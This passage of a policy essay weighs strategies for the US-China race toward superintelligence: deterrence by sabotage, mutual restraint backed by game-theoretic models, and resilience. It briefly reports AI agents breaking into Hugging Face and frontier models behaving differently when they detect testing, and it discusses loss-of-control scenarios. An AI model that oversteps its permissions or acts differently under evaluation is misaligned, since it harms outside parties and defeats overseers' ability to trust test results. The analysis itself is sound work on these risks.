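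A delay could be enough to prevent a monopoly. Epoch puts the average American lead over China at the AI frontier at seven months, and Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the 2026 lead at only two to three. A six-month delay from sabotage could erase most or all of such a lead. But if the United States slowed China's projects by the same amount, it would regain its lead, and neither side would have prevented a superintelligence that nobody could control. The reply therefore supports MAIM more as a way to preserve the balance of power than as a way to prevent loss of control, which was half of the original case for it.

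### Hidden and scattered computers

A state that expected sabotage might move its computers underground or spread the work across many sites. Wildeford and Delaney think better techniques for training a model in several places at once could make the second option practical.

For now, big AI projects are hard to hide. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports an estimate that a site Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana draws 751 megawatts. Hendrycks and colleagues say that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Rivals could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could cut off the supply of new chips for months or years, though the project would keep the chips it had already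 installed.

One attack on data centres has already taken place. On 1 March 2026, the day after the American campaign against Iran began, Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, and customers in the region lost service. Iran later threatened a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates that belongs to OpenAI's Stargate project, but did not attack it. The episode shows that cheap drones can damage expensive buildings. But Iran was already at war and its targets were nearby, so the episode is weak evidence of whether China could, or would, disable dozens of sites in the United States.

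In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr argues that the threat of sabotage is not credible, because neither country could do the necessary damage without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja would point to cyberattacks, which don't depend on missile range, but nobody has shown that hackers could disable a country's whole AI industry.

Their reply is therefore strongest for a single large project in the next few years. The original paper accepts that AI development may one day need less computing power in one place. It proposes a ban on fortification to keep projects vulnerable, but the leading state has the most to lose by agreeing.

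### The risk of escalation

Wildeford and Delaney think fear of retaliation might deter the saboteur instead. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might decide that possible American domination is a smaller risk than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that sabotage is a form of self-defence. They expect more governments to agree as the stakes become clearer, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

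This might justify sabotage, but sabotage would still be dangerous. A Chinese leader would care most about how Washington would respond, and Washington would probably see an attack on American companies as an attack on the country. The ladder helps because China can start with something small. But it could also mislead both sides, with China expecting the Americans to back down after each step and the Americans expecting China to stop.

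Some American strategists already discuss such attacks, which gives the prediction some support. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describes a report by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, on what the United States could do if China reached AGI first. Stokes suggests trying cyberattacks or infiltration before bombing, which he calls the most dangerous option. But governments plan for many wars they never fight, so a list of options is weak evidence that a state that expected to fall behind would attack.

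Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the danger of escalation comes from the race itself, and that MAIM's rules would reduce it. That is plausible if both governments accept the rules. If only one does, it may carry out an attack that it considers limited and legitimate but that the other interprets as the start of a war.

### Delaney's odds

One of the two critics, Delaney, later wrote *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which splits the prediction into three premises and assigns a probability to each. He assumes that the United States is ahead.

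| Premise | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China sabotages American AI and delays it by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25%, but the result is sensitive to small changes. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points would give about 39%, and lowering each by ten would give about 15%. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, but they show where people disagree.

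The first premise could fail if Chinese leaders doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, or trust their nuclear weapons to protect them from it. Delaney still thinks the premise is likely to hold, because he expects China to follow American progress closely. The second could fail if China fears retaliation or believes it can quickly copy what the Americans build. If China were two or three months behind, copying would look more attractive than sabotage.

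The third premise depends on American politics. Delaney thinks most Americans care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating China. He also expects China to offer to slow its own AI in return, which would make a deal easier to accept. But hawks might portray any concession as weakness. The second and third premises affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

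The calculation leaves out the outcome MAIM's supporters want most, which is that the threat alone deters a rival. Delaney's second premise requires sabotage to happen, but he acknowledges elsewhere that the United States might choose not to race if it expected that it would be attacked and would then back down. The chance that MAIM slows AI in some way could therefore be higher than 25%. The chance that MAIM lasts for years is lower, because Delaney thinks a lasting standoff would need reliable ways to check that neither side was cheating.

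He treats the advice as a separate question, which depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how bad it would be to share the future with China. Someone who thinks developers will almost certainly fail without a long delay might accept a serious risk of war to get one, but someone who expects them to succeed without one would not.

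### What the authors say now

In a September 2025 essay with Khoja, Hendrycks still defended MAIM but gave more weight to cooperation. The original paper said the standoff would stabilise relations without lengthy treaty negotiations. The essay says only minimal forms of MAIM can do without new treaties, and that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. It also presents MAIM as a way to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can build something better.

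Wang's position has shifted further. Transformer reports that in January 2025, weeks before the paper came out, he was urging Trump to win the "AI War". The paper then argued for deterrence instead of a race to superintelligence. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that Wang wrote in a November 2026 essay that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI that improves itself without limits. According to Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*, he expects AI to automate AI research, which the paper had proposed to deter.

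In the passages of the essay that news outlets quoted, Wang does not mention sabotage, so he neither defends nor withdraws MAIM there. But the remedy he supports differs from that of the 2025 paper, which said that voluntary pauses by companies could not change the contest between states. In a follow-up post, which ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces, he praised Meta's part in the voluntary "SI Accords" between AI companies and the White House, and cited Zuckerberg's call for every laboratory to use most of its computing power to serve customers rather than to make AI improve itself. Meta would benefit if its competitors followed that advice, and it would restrain a Chinese laboratory only if that laboratory chose to follow it.

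## The case for stopping or slowing together

Supporters of the third view want states to hold back by agreement, rather than through threats as under MAIM. States would either not build superintelligence until it is safe or approach it more slowly. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a ban on building it until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supported doing so. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports an FLI poll in which 64% of Americans agreed that developers should not build superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

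In an earlier letter, from March 2023, FLI asked only for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Over 30,000 people signed it. Other proposals would create new institutions. Rendall and colleagues list plans for an international agency to regulate superintelligence, which OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023, and for a single international project with a monopoly on advanced AI research. The single project resembles failed American plans from the 1940s for international control of atomic energy, and Rendall and colleagues expect it to face some of the same obstacles. Amodei's plan to pace frontier AI development is one of the milder proposals.

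Many critics accept that a halt would be good for everyone if everyone kept to it, but object that each state would do better by carrying on while the others stopped. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

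### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) answer people like Aschenbrenner by accepting their assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. They argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the state that does it.

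The first danger is war. Like the supporters of MAIM, Katzke and Futerman think China would have a strong reason to stop an American project before it was finished. They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this:

- China might not have realised how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have no rival to race against.
- The United States might keep its project secret. That is unlikely, because the project would need enormous data centres, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
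- China might expect to win the race itself. The race would then be close, and the United States would have no spare time for safety.

Better security does not solve the problem, because if China can't keep up by stealing the research, it has more reason to attack.

The second danger is loss of control. An AI that could defeat any army would threaten its own developers if it escaped their control. A lead is decisive only if AI improves very fast, because otherwise rivals would have time to catch up. Such fast progress also makes loss of control more likely, because it leaves developers little time to work out how to control each new system.

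The third danger comes from winning the race. Whoever controlled the superintelligence, perhaps one company or a few officials, would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman think an American victory could therefore end the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect.

Rendall and colleagues also warn of war and loss of control, but their third risk is being overtaken by a rival. They add that racing would take time and money away from research on controlling AI and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety.

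The argument is stronger against people who want a decisive lead than against those who want only a modest one. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

Holding back may make sense for a state only if its rivals do too. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build one, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The United States considers those two outcomes equally bad. A government that cared only about national survival would build the superintelligence, accepting a 10% risk of losing control to avoid the 20% risk. But if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5%, the same government would hold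 back.

### A danger that rivals share

Rendall and colleagues write that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligence. In an ordinary arms race, one side's failure helps the other. If a Soviet missile blew up on its launch pad, the United States was a little safer. But a superintelligence that escaped Chinese control could harm the United States too, by copying itself across the internet and taking resources that people everywhere need.

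The United States and China share only part of this problem. The United States would rather win the contest than lose it, and might prefer that China had no superintelligence at all. But if China is going to build one, the United States should want it to be well controlled. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They suggest that states could share methods for controlling AI in the same way, and that joint safety research might succeed even if efforts to restrict AI fail.

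Incidents in the summer of 2026 made the danger less hypothetical. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR, a research group that tests AI systems, each published an investigation. The UK AI Security Institute published a report on a security incident. Rendall and colleagues cite all three reports as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them. They add that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently when they can. A government therefore can't rely on good test results, whether its own or a rival's.

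The Hugging Face case also shows that outsiders can suffer when a developer's controls fail. The incidents are good evidence that present safeguards sometimes fail. They are much weaker evidence that a future system would escape permanently, because the systems involved are far less capable than a superintelligence.

### When is it rational to hold back?

Whether two states can restrain themselves depends on their incentives. Critics of a moratorium usually assume that states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma instead, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does too.

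*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), works out when each game applies. In its model, two equal countries choose between a baseline pace of AGI development and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI first. The winner gains A, and the other gains a smaller amount, B, by adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the more careful country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the risk of misuse, conflict or an uncontrolled AGI.

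Suppose that winning is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that holds back alone has a 30% chance of winning. If both countries hold back, each can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. If only one races, it can expect 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, which is 16 more than if both hold back, and the rival that holds back can expect 44. Both figures are before the shared cost, which the table subtracts whenever anyone races.

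| What the two states do | Payoffs if the shared cost is 10 | Payoffs if the shared cost is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| One races alone | 66 for the racer, 34 for the other | 46 for the racer, 14 for the other |
| Both race | 50 each | 30 each |

When the shared cost is 10, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 66 instead of 60 if the rival holds back, and 50 instead of 34 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 50 each, though they would get 60 each if both held back. When the cost is 30, a state that races alone gets 46, which is less than the 60 it would get under mutual restraint, so neither has a reason to break an agreement. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If that product is less than c, mutual restraint is stable.

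But mutual racing is also stable. Even when the cost is 30, a state that expects its rival to race should race too, since it gets 30 by racing and 14 by holding back. In this model one racer is enough to endanger both countries, so a state that holds back alone gives up its chance of winning without making itself any safer.

The payoffs also determine how much a state must trust its rival before holding back. If the shared cost is 30, a state should hold back when it thinks its rival is at least 53% likely to do the same (16 divided by 30). If the cost is 160, a 10% chance is enough. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that states need less certainty about each other when a race would be more disastrous.

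The paper's payoff table seems to contain a mistake. Read in the usual way, it gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did. Swapping those two numbers makes the table match the paper's description. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same.

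Changes in AI itself could turn one game into the other. If a country can easily copy the winner, as Chinese companies partly do now, coming second is worth more. If second place were worth 80 instead of 20, a country would gain only 4 by racing alone, so restraint would be stable even if the shared loss from racing were only 10.

Safety research could have the opposite effect. If it reduced the shared cost from 30 to 10, each state would have a reason to break an agreement that had been stable. Both would then race and get 50 each, which is less than the 60 they had under the agreement but more than the 30 they would have got from the more dangerous race. So safety research is valuable when states are going to race anyway, but it can make restraint harder to maintain.

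### What if states can respond to each other?

Governments change their pace over time, so Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds, each of which has some chance of producing AGI. In one version, both countries begin by holding back, but if either accelerates, both race from then on.

This can make an agreement stable even in the first column of the table, where the shared loss is only 10. Suppose that each round has a 10% chance of producing AGI, and ignore what the countries earn from AI in the meantime. A country that cheats gains an average of 1.6, a tenth of 16, before its rival responds, but it starts a race in which it will lose 10, so cheating isn't worthwhile. If the chance were 80%, cheating would gain it 12.8 and would be worthwhile.

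Restraint is easier when AI advances slowly and states can detect cheating quickly, because a rival that speeds up then gains less before the other state responds. An intelligence explosion might be over before the other side could react. If AGI is still far off, an agreement can also hold while both countries earn more from AI by developing it carefully than by racing.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would see the most economic growth if they cooperated, but they sabotage each other instead. Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible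 only when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI to others.

The two RAND papers therefore disagree about whether repetition helps. One possible reason is that countries in Root's model can attack each other, whereas the only punishment in the earlier model is to speed up. In both models, though, a large enough shared risk can make cooperation worthwhile.

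### Four possible worlds

Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as equals, whereas Roussel and colleagues allow one to be ahead. The Roussel paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with FLI, which campaigns for the moratorium the paper defends.

In one model, each state either races or pauses to make its AI as safe as possible. There is a 15% chance of catastrophe for everyone if a state that raced wins, and none if a state that paused wins. The 15% is a rough estimate based on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes such as extinction or permanent loss of control.

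Four parameters determine which of four "worlds" the states are in: the size of the leader's advantage, how much better it is to win than to lose, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how uncertain the technology is. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case in which the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low. It shows the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely, so a harm of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

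| World | What the states do | Cost of catastrophe if they are level | Cost of catastrophe if the leader is well ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

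"Well ahead" here means that the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. A lead this large makes the leader more willing to pause, because it would probably win anyway. But the laggard has more to gain by cutting corners, so it will join the pause only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 3.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If the two states were level, 1.6 times would be enough.

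The cost of catastrophe is the most important parameter in the paper, but two others also change the results. If losing is less bad, states need less fear of catastrophe to pause. When the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the two thresholds for level rivals fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Greater technological uncertainty also lowers the thresholds. In the case shown in the table, racing against a level rival that has paused raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If the uncertainty doubles, racing raises it only to 68%, and the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 2.2.

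In the RAND model, a frightened state may pause even if its rival races, because the harm occurs as soon as either country accelerates. If the danger instead depends on who wins, a careful state has some chance of preventing a catastrophe by staying in the race with a safer system. Which assumption is more realistic depends on whether a safe superintelligence could stop a rival from building an unsafe one later.

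### Leaders may think the risk is small

All these results depend on how dangerous leaders believe a race is, whatever the true risk. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same danger, and they say the results would change if the two disagreed. Suppose one government estimates the shared cost at 10 and the other estimates it at 30. The first will race whatever happens. If the second knows this, it will race too, so the less worried government in effect decides for both.

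Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control of AI is growing. They cite the expert statements of 2023, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed that November, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then set up. This is fairly weak evidence that the leaders who matter now share that fear, because much of it comes from before Trump, who plays down the risks, returned to office. Rendall and colleagues also note that a round of dismissals in early 2025 included most of the federal employees who worked on AI.

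Katzke and Futerman would reply that leaders who take superintelligence seriously enough to race for it should also take seriously the risk of losing control of it. But a leader could consistently believe that superintelligence will be both extremely powerful and obedient. To answer that leader, Katzke and Futerman need their further claims that only very rapid progress would produce a decisive advantage and that rapid progress makes control harder.

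Other leaders might understand the risk and accept it. Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, fear that officials would tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, and recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view about the first atomic test, saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

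In the winner-takes-all case of Roussel and colleagues' model, the loser of the race gets zero. If a leader thinks being dominated is as bad as extinction, catastrophe also counts as zero, so it is no worse than losing. Two evenly matched rivals whose leaders both think this way would race.

### Is slower development safer?

Some analysts doubt that speed is the problem. In a paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps describes how faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite her among writers who think AGI could reduce misperception and miscalculation. If it does, most of the benefits would come after AGI existed, while many of the dangers Katzke and Futerman describe come from the attempt to build it.

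Abraham and colleagues concede that faster development might not be riskier. They also suggest that it could cause small accidents, and that a public backlash might then stall progress and erase the racer's advantage. Leaders who expected this would have less reason to race.

### There may be more than one winner

Both numerical models have exactly one winner. In reality, the loser could go on to build its own superintelligence, and so could other countries. If several states will have superintelligence before long, coming first is worth less, and restraint is more attractive. But each new project is another chance to lose control, so more states would have to hold back.

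Rendall and colleagues call the second problem the "unilateralist's curse". When many parties can do something dangerous, the least cautious one determines the outcome. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, including several whose developers dismissed safety concerns. Roussel and colleagues expect that pausing would be rational in fewer situations if their model had more players. They justify using two because the necessary computing power and talent are concentrated in very few places, which is reasonable for now.

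Because both models assume a winner, they also don't describe the ban FLI wants. Even if both states hold back, one of them still builds the AI first, only more safely. Under a successful ban nobody would build superintelligence, so no state would have to fear domination by the first to build it. The models may therefore underestimate how attractive a real ban would be to a frightened government. But they also leave out the benefits of superintelligence that states would have to give up for as long as the ban lasted.

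### A halt may favour a cheat

Aschenbrenner's main objection to a treaty is that a state could secretly break it and win. Katzke and Futerman reply that in a trust dilemma a state has no reason to cheat unless it expects the other to cheat. The two sides would therefore need only moderate confidence in each other, which they could gain by checking for the very large data centres that a superintelligence project currently requires.

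This reply depends on what the potential cheat believes. If Chinese leaders thought they could build a superintelligence safely while the United States waited, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and a history of mutual restraint would not change their incentives. Roussel and colleagues' Subversion world has the same problem: the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the laggard sees its chance to overtake.

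A halt could also shrink the leader's advantage. If it covered only systems beyond the existing frontier, Chinese companies could catch up with American ones without breaking the agreement. The United States would still have far more computing power, but it would have less of a head start if the agreement collapsed. An agreement to slow down together would reduce this problem, because the leader would keep improving its models.

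Rendall and colleagues doubt that restrictions could last forever. As algorithms improve, developers will probably need less computing power to build a superintelligence, and eventually widely available hardware may be enough. A halt would then depend on the restraint of many more people than those running two governments and a handful of companies. If Rendall and colleagues are right, a halt could delay superintelligence, perhaps for a long time, but researchers would have to use that time to learn how to control one before someone else built it.

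## The case for building resilience instead of racing or threatening

If a halt can only delay superintelligence, states will eventually have to live with rivals that have it. The fourth view is that they should prepare by making themselves hard to disable. RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. A state can build much of it alone, without winning a race or getting its rival's consent.

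### The Rideout strategy

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on getting through the arrival of AGI without a strategic disaster. It would do this by making its AI industry harder to damage and by developing ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI gives its rivals.

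The name recalls a term from nuclear strategy, where a force that can "ride out" an attack can survive it and then respond. Early in the Cold War, a surprise attack could have destroyed many American bombers on the ground. Hardened silos and missile submarines later gave both superpowers a second-strike capability, so their leaders had less reason to fire at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller were inspired by the developments that made that rivalry more stable.

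An AI industry offers many more targets than a missile force. In his chapter of the Perry World House collection, Mueller listed laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power plants, the models themselves, and people such as researchers and investors. Each needs a different kind of protection. A data centre might need missile defences, while a researcher might need protection from assassins or bribery. A country can also hide its facilities, mislead attackers about where to find them, and keep spare capacity at other sites, including in allied countries.

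The second part of the strategy concerns rival capabilities that change quickly and could lead to aggression or escalation. In the same chapter, Mueller writes that enthusiasts expect AGI to provide unstoppable weapons and cyberattacks, a defence against nuclear missiles, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating another country's politics. According to the *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog critique of the Rideout paper, the plan includes an intelligence centre to watch for dangerous uses of AI and a new agency to help develop countermeasures in time.

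Rideout does not aim for victory because winning depends on too many things going right. The same critique lists five assumptions that the RAND paper questions: that the United States will get to AGI first, that the benefits will come quickly, that rivals won't attack beforehand, that the advantage will last, and that American society will cope with the disruption. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, all five would be true only about a third of the time.

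Trying to win can also make the race more dangerous. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger says that countries acting on expectations about AGI become unpredictable and may misunderstand each other. The resilience strategy doesn't try to slow AI down either, and one of its aims is to avoid disrupting American progress. Protection should be useful whether AGI arrives early or late. Mueller adds that most of the argument holds even if advanced AI turns out not to be a single general system.

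### Mazarr's alternative

Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, calls his version "Resilient Equilibrium". He proposes it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* as a replacement for MAIM, and it has four elements:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would also cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
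- The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI, on accidents and on who is behind an attack.
- It would keep investing in AI so as not to fall decisively behind.
- It would protect its AI industry and prepare the rest of society for disruption, with better cybersecurity, public training, and plans for running essential services when some systems fail.

The last element matters most to Mazarr, who thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. In his view, peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas MAIM would have states constantly ready to strike first.

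His programme assumes that superintelligence will come in many steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single step would let one country dominate the other. A breakthrough in software might arrive years before one in biology, where experiments take time and results are hard to predict. He expects a series of smaller dangers instead, including attacks by criminals or terrorists and accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, in which developers can't control their AI.

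### How protection changes the incentives

Suppose, for example, that American leaders fear China is about to build an AI that could cut the president off from the country's missile submarines. They rate the harm from losing their deterrent at 100, and the harm from attacking Chinese data centres first, including the war that might follow, at 30. If they think the AI has a 50% chance of succeeding, the expected harm from waiting is 50, so attacking looks less harmful.

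Now suppose the United States has protected the system. As Delaney points out, a state can thoroughly disconnect its nuclear command from outside networks ("air-gap" it). It can also keep aircraft ready to relay orders if the ground stations fail. If these measures reduce the chance of success to 5%, the expected loss from waiting is only 5, and an attack no longer makes sense.

China's incentives change too. Suppose China values disabling the American deterrent at 100, and rushing its AI adds accident risks with an expected harm of 20. If the AI has a 50% chance of disabling the deterrent, rushing brings an expected gain of 50, which outweighs the harm. At 5%, the expected gain is only 5, so China would do better to take its time, though it might still rush for commercial reasons.

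The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates that beliefs about protection matter as much as the protection itself. American leaders who don't trust their own command system may still attack, and Chinese leaders who doubt that it is secure may still rush. The United States can't fully reassure either group by publishing the details, because that would help an attacker. Air gaps can also fail, as when Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection. The 5% estimate would have to stay accurate against a much cleverer attacker, although Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to hold.

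Attacks on data centres are harder to deter this way than nuclear strikes, because a failed hack may do the attacker almost no harm, while a failed nuclear strike would be a catastrophe for the attacker. Mueller notes that if attackers lose little by trying, even a tiny chance of success can make an attack worthwhile. Stronger defences then need to be backed by the ability to trace attacks and recover from them.

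### What is left after the accidents

The argument so far is about avoiding war. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience could also help a country get ahead. He describes five AI races: to develop AGI, to spread AI through the economy, to dominate the world's AI ecosystem, to use AI for military and intelligence purposes, and to avoid a decline in safety that ends in disaster. The first gets most of the attention, but reaching AGI would only be the start of a long period in which countries try to benefit from it.

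AI would also do damage during that period. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex systems with closely connected parts will have accidents whatever their designers do. Adding AI agents to power grids or banks would make them even more complex. In a Deloitte survey, only one in five companies already using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Jackson therefore thinks countries should aim for the largest benefit after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption.

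He describes a race in which the runner-up gets AGI later but has 5% lower costs from AI damage. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, damage costs the winner 90 a year, and the winner has a two-year head start. The winner gains 10 a year and the runner-up gains 14.5, so the runner-up overtakes the winner in total gains about four and a half years after getting AGI. If the damage costs the winner 102 a year, the winner loses 2 a year while the runner-up gains 3.1.

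This depends heavily on AI being very destructive. If the winner loses only 10 a year to damage, the same 5% saving comes to 0.5 a year, and the runner-up needs 360 years to catch up. The example also assumes that the winner doesn't use its head start to hold others back. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to provide a decisive strategic advantage would say there won't be a long second race.

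Jackson finds that the main American and Chinese AI plans include measures to manage risk, but largely do not treat those measures as a way to gain an advantage over other countries. If he is right, both governments are neglecting a benefit they would get even if they never fought each other.

### Too slow or too expensive?

Armed forces change slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that defence planners think decades ahead, and that the newest American submarines and fighters may stay in service until late this century. If AI research produced ten years of progress in one, a threat might change before a country had finished protecting itself against it. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* warns that trying to withstand the transition might then merely postpone defeat.

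RAND's *Infinite Potential* suggests that the United States still has much work to do on resilience. It describes seven games, played between June 2025 and April 2026, in which former federal officials and others acted as US policymakers. In the games, China exploited public anger about AI and lost jobs, which hardened data centres would not have calmed, and then moved on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to determine who was responsible in time to respond. Two-hour games are weak evidence of what China would do, but these did reveal weaknesses in American preparations.

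Supporters can reply that some protections don't take decades. A hospital can practise working without its computers this year, and a company can store copies of its models at several sites. Mazarr's gradual path would also leave time for slower projects, and Mueller expects AGI no earlier than the 2030s, with several more years before armies and economies use it widely. This reply is reasonable if the transition is slow, but weak if there is an intelligence explosion.

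The cost is also disputed. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* says that the Rideout paper calls its strategy relatively cheap, but that this is doubtful because spare sites and tighter security would use money and engineers that companies need for research. Mueller concedes in his earlier chapter that a country pays most of the cost in advance, and that an attacker can choose targets the country has left unprotected. Private companies may also refuse to become less efficient for national security. The best reply is that AI companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so even expensive protection might be a small part of the total, but nobody has published a convincing budget.

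### Threats that nobody foresees

A superintelligence might invent a weapon that no current defence could stop, but supporters of resilience can answer that some preparations don't depend on knowing the threat. A spare transformer helps restore electricity whether a storm, a missile or a hacker destroyed the first one. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* makes the related point that analysts can often warn about a whole class of threats before they understand how anyone would carry one out. But general preparations limit damage only if the country survives the first attack.

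Rideout's countermeasures need more specific knowledge. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* argues that it is contradictory to criticise MAIM for assuming that spies can tell when a rival is close to AGI, while relying on spies to notice dangerous military uses of AI. The tasks differ somewhat, because a new weapon usually has to leave the laboratory for testing and production. Mistakes would also be less dangerous than under MAIM, because a false alarm might only waste money on an unnecessary defence. But the objection remains strong for secret cyber weapons.

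### Could defence look like preparation for attack?

China might see American hardening as a sign that the United States is preparing to seize a monopoly on superintelligence and expects a fight. Mueller replies that most ways of protecting an AI industry give a country little new power to attack. This is true of a backup generator, but some measures are more ambiguous.

A defence threatens a rival mainly when it weakens the rival's ability to retaliate. A protected American command system ensures that the United States can strike back, but it doesn't stop Chinese missiles. A system that could shoot those missiles down might make it safer for the United States to strike first. Even sheltering civilians can alarm a rival. In the 1970s some American analysts read Soviet civil defence as preparation for fighting and winning a nuclear war. The military countermeasures in Rideout are therefore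 more likely to frighten China than the spare data centres are.

Mazarr would combine protection with openness about American policy, restraint in using new capabilities and promises not to attack AI programmes. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

### What weaker states gain

Most countries have no large AI industry to duplicate. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that even nuclear weapons would only give a country time to improve its defences. A country without AI comparable to its rival's could not improve them quickly enough and would eventually lose its power.

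Jackson is more hopeful because countries that adopt AI later can learn from the leaders' mistakes and don't have to pay for winning the race. In his worse scenarios, protection would also keep accidents abroad from ruining them. However, this advice suits a world in which the leading powers leave others alone. A small country with reliable hospitals and power stations would cope better with a cyberattack, but it would still have little to bargain with against a rival with superintelligent AI. Allies could share spare computing power and help each other trace attacks, but this would make them more dependent on their strongest member.

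### Where resilience supports an agreement

A state can build resilience without an agreement with its rivals, but supporters of resilience do not oppose one. Mueller recommends talks between the United States and China on reducing AI risks. Some domestic measures would help with both resilience and an agreement. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* finds that a state can't prove it is keeping to an agreement unless it first oversees its own AI companies, for example by registering computing power, auditing facilities and requiring reports of incidents. Incident reports would also help a government contain an accident before it spread.

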